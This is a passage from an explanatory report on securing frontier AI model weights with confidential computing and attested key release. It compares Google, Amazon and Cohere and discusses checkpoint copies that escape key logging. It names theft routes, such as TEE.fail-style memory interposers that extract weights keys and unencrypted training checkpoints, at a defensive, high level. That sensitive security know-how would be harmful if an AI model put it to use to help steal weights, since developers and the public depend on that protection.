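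If Google certifies the TPUs, the evidence would be stronger outside Google's data centres than inside them. Google plans to let selected customers install the 8tx in their own buildings. There, Google would certify the chip and another company would operate it, so neither could easily fake the evidence alone. In Google's own cloud, a developer would depend on Google for the accelerator, the building and possibly the verifier, and AMD would be the only outside party.

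Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, argued that the technology lowers the risk that physical operators will reach sensitive data, even in other companies' facilities. That is probably true of an ordinary technician. But the 8tx uses AMD's Zen 5 generation, which TEE.fail affects, so an operator with an interposer might be able to extract a weights key from it.

Amazon controls even more of the system. It designs the Trainium chips and the Nitro system that isolates its virtual machines, runs the data centres, and endorses the keys that sign Nitro's attestation. A developer can use that attestation to release keys only to virtual machines running approved software. This protects against someone who has stolen the developer's own cloud account, and against many mistakes.

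Attestation on Amazon's Trainium chips offers little protection against Amazon itself, because no separate chip maker signs the evidence. The developer also has to establish whether the evidence covers the chips or only the virtual machine that controls them. If it covers only the virtual machine, the release record shows where the key went but doesn't identify the chips that then held the weights.

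### What companies have said they run

The clearest documented case is Model Vault Encrypted, a service from Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. The service runs the model in a confidential VM with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that Intel Trust Authority checks the evidence, and that the customer's software refuses to connect if the environment isn't genuine or is running unexpected code. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere and the cloud provider among the parties that can't read customers' prompts. Cohere says outsiders can rebuild its VM image and audit the source.

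This is close to the chain a developer needs for its weights, and it shows that a company can offer the main parts as a product. However, Cohere built it to protect customers' prompts and the model's responses. The relying party is the customer's software, which sends a prompt once attestation succeeds, whereas a key service would release a decryption key at that point. Cohere could load the weights from an unencrypted file and still keep every promise it makes about prompts. Cohere's security model also doesn't describe a log of key releases.

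Cohere acknowledges remaining risks, including attacks that require "deep physical access", such as chip probing. Since TEE.fail, that category looks too narrow, because tapping a memory module takes much less skill than probing a chip.

Anthropic's detailed public document on confidential inference is its design paper with Pattern Labs. The paper describes how confidential inference should work, but it doesn't state that Anthropic runs Claude that way. Clinton's assurance that Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud doesn't establish this either, since a company could meet a general security standard by other means.

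When Gemini runs in Google's own data centres, Google is both the developer and the provider, so it doesn't need attestation to check on a partner. It may still want attestation to guard against its own employees and intruders. The restriction on TPUs in confidential VMs applied to customers and isn't evidence of how Google protects Gemini internally.

Outsiders judging Anthropic, Google or OpenAI therefore need specific statements. A claim to use confidential computing could refer to users' data, to weights or to both. It is more informative if the company also names the machines that must pass attestation before they receive a weights key, and who checks those machines.

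Release records are more sensitive. Cohere's documents, the Pattern Labs paper and Clinton's reply contain none. A developer has good reason not to publish them in full, because they would reveal its chips and software, but it could regularly publish the log's latest hash instead.

### Copies that never go through the key service

Even if every server that runs the finished model used attested key release, the developer would still have other copies of the weights. Many of these are checkpoints, complete copies saved during a long training run so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work.

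Suppose a training run lasts 90 days and saves a checkpoint every four hours, for a total of 540 files. Those from the last few days may be nearly as good as the finished model. If the training software writes them unencrypted, anyone who can read the storage can copy one without requesting a key, and the key service will have no record of it.

Training a model in confidential mode is harder than running the finished model in it. Asad and Grunseid's 11% to 13% applies to a single server. A frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs across many servers, and confidential mode would cut off the GPUs' direct connection to the network. For now, a developer should assume that its training cluster holds readable weights.

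After training, the developer makes more copies of the weights so that researchers can test the model, fine-tune it and produce compressed versions. A four-bit version of a trillion-parameter model is half the size of the eight-bit original and may be almost as useful to a thief.

The developer can bring some of these copies under the same control by encrypting each checkpoint as the software writes it, with a key that the key service holds. Opening the file then requires a key request, which leaves a log entry. If the requesting machine has no trusted execution environment, the entry contains only an account name and a network address, with no signed evidence of where the key went. The entry can still show, for example, that someone opened a three-month-old checkpoint that nobody had a reason to use.

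Deleting old checkpoints is simpler. A developer that keeps only the last 20 of the 540 has far fewer files to encrypt and account for, provided it also deletes the backups of the rest.
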